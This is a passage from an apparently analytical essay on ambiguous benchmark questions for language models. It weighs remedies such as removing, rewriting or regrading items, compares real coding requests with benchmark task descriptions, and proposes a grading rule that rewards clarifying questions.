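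This kind of review can miss unclear wording because the reviewers assessed papers rather than individual questions. Bean and colleagues call GSM8K "generally valid" and note that people tested its questions before release, but Vendrow and colleagues judged nearly 9% of the GSM8K questions they sampled to be badly written.

### What each remedy keeps and loses

| Remedy | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
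| Remove the item | The wording and grading of the other items | Coverage of topics where ambiguity is common |
| Rewrite the question | The topic and a single answer | The user's own wording, and perhaps some difficulty |
| Accept every valid answer | The user's own wording | Any test of finding the likeliest reading |
| Supply context | The query, now with a definite standard | The test of a model's default answer |
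| Let the model ask | The choice between asking and answering | A simple grader, since someone has to reply |
| Report clear and unclear items separately | All the items and their original wording | Precision, because each group is smaller |

Removing unclear questions is the simplest option, and sometimes the only practical one. Vendrow and colleagues dropped every badly written question because many had no simple fix. One maths question referred to a curve but left out its equations, so repairing it would have meant inventing a new problem.

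Removing flawed questions can inflate scores if reviewers look only at questions that a particular model fails. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six benchmarks. For the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, they reviewed only those that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt, so any flawed question it had answered correctly by luck would have stayed in. The set shrank from 202 questions to 116, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. On average, it answered about 96 of the original 202 correctly and 91 of the remaining 116, so its score rose only because there were fewer questions.

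The same audit gives a rare estimate of how much rewriting alone can change a score. Its physicists wrote their own answers to 56 problems from CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on these with the original wording and 87.5% after the physicists repaired unclear problems and dropped two, so clearer wording added about five points. The published score, on the full set of 70 problems, was only 32.3%. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of that much larger gap to differences in grading.

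Revised questions may also be easier than unrevised ones. By the formula above, GPT-5.2 got about 40% of the unrevised questions in Humanity's Last Exam right, compared with 52% of the revised ones after correction. All seven models scored higher on the revised questions, though Gemini 3 Pro did so by only about a point. The revisions may have made the questions easier, but the unrevised group also includes questions whose validity Zhai and colleagues could not settle, which would lower scores on that group. They also used models' answers to help find faults, which tends to pick out questions that models can answer and may have contributed to the difference.

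Adding detail can hurt performance when the query is a long set of instructions. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that putting every requirement into one prompt made models perform worse, because they have trouble following long, complex instructions.

Accepting more answers works well when people can list them all. A coarser grading scale can have a similar effect without a list. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related dictionary senses, the lexicographers agreed more often and the models scored higher, but the test no longer covered the finer distinctions. Min and colleagues instead asked for every plausible answer and gave partial credit for incomplete lists. Models then don't have to guess which interpretation the answer key uses, but the test measures how thoroughly they search as well as whether they can answer the question.

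Supplying context with an unclear question tests how well models adapt to a user. In an experiment by Malaviya and colleagues, adding context reversed which model people preferred in two of three pairs.

Separate scores avoid most of these losses, but the unclear group may be too small to rank models. If 5% of 1,000 items are unclear, a 50% pass rate on those 50 items has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Someone also has to decide which items are unclear. Zhai and colleagues sorted Humanity's Last Exam into 668 verified questions, 1,143 revised ones and 689 that remain uncertain, so users can at least leave out the last group or score it separately.

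### The case for keeping unclear questions

The main objection to cleaning is that real users ask unclear questions and a good model should handle them, so a cleaned benchmark tests models under conditions that users seldom create. Tamkin and colleagues point out that benchmark designers take care to make each task clear, while everyday users often don't. Shrivastava and Aoyagui (2025), in *DICE*, similarly object that medical benchmarks based on licensing exams leave out much of the ambiguity of real cases.

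The best evidence on real use comes from coding. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to classify 718 opening requests that developers had sent to coding agents and 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the developer only stated the problem, sometimes with incidental details such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions contained so little information.

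A request can leave out details without being underspecified, because some details don't matter. Kim and colleagues made several versions of 381 benchmark tasks, varying the information in each. Steps for reproducing a bug and details of the user's system made no measurable difference, but stating the desired behaviour raised the success rate on bug fixes by 8 points.

When the task descriptions resembled real requests, the share of tasks solved by the seven models fell by 6.4 points on average. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, but it had trailed the two models it overtook by a point or less, so chance could explain the change in rank.

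Rates for chat are harder to compare. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) used GPT-4o to label 500 real questions from WildChat, and it classified more than 75% as underspecified. They selected English questions of 15 to 100 characters, which leaves little room for detail. With a similarly broad prompt in Su and Cardie's study, GPT-4o flagged 72% of a set of benchmark questions from AmbigNQ. The WildChat result therefore doesn't show that real questions are less clear than benchmark ones.

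### A grading rule for unclear requests

An ordinary answer key is a poor test of how well a model handles unclear requests, even if most real requests are unclear. Kim and colleagues removed information from the descriptions but kept the original hidden tests. Some of the 6.4-point drop may therefore come from solutions that satisfied the shorter description but failed tests written for the longer one. Making queries more realistic without changing the grader can create more defective items.

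A model gets no credit for asking a clarifying question when it is graded against an answer key, so its best strategy is to guess, even when the most likely reading of the question has only a 25% chance of being the intended one.

Now let a simulated user reply, and let a right answer after a clarifying question earn 1 − c, where c is the cost of interrupting the user. Suppose the model knows the answer under every reading, and the likeliest reading is the intended one with probability p. Asking is then the better choice whenever

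p < 1 − c.

With c at 0.2, the model should answer the *Harry Potter* question directly if more than 80% of people who ask it mean the cinema release, and ask for clarification if fewer do. A model that always asks for clarification can score at most 80%, so the rule also penalises needless questions. A benchmark's developers could set c low for medical advice, where a wrong assumption can do harm, and high for trivia.

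Such a rule would test a skill that models have often lacked. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an analysis of conversation logs in which people were 15 times as likely as models to ask follow-up questions. A model that guesses well once may also fail to do so again. *What Prompts Don't Say* tested 60 requirements across three tasks and found that models often met requirements left out of the prompt, but did so inconsistently. Model updates were also more likely to disrupt this than to stop models from meeting stated requirements. A benchmark could measure this inconsistency by sending the same unclear request many times and to successive versions of a model.

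When a model can't ask for clarification, a benchmark can compare it with the best possible guesser. In another part of their labelling experiment, Tamkin and colleagues gave models and people up to 20 examples, one at a time, and compared the results with an ideal learner. This learner guesses until the examples rule out all but one rule, then makes no mistakes. The comparison therefore doesn't penalize a model for not knowing what the examples haven't yet revealed. The best of the 2022 models did better than the human participants, but every model fell well short of the ideal learner.
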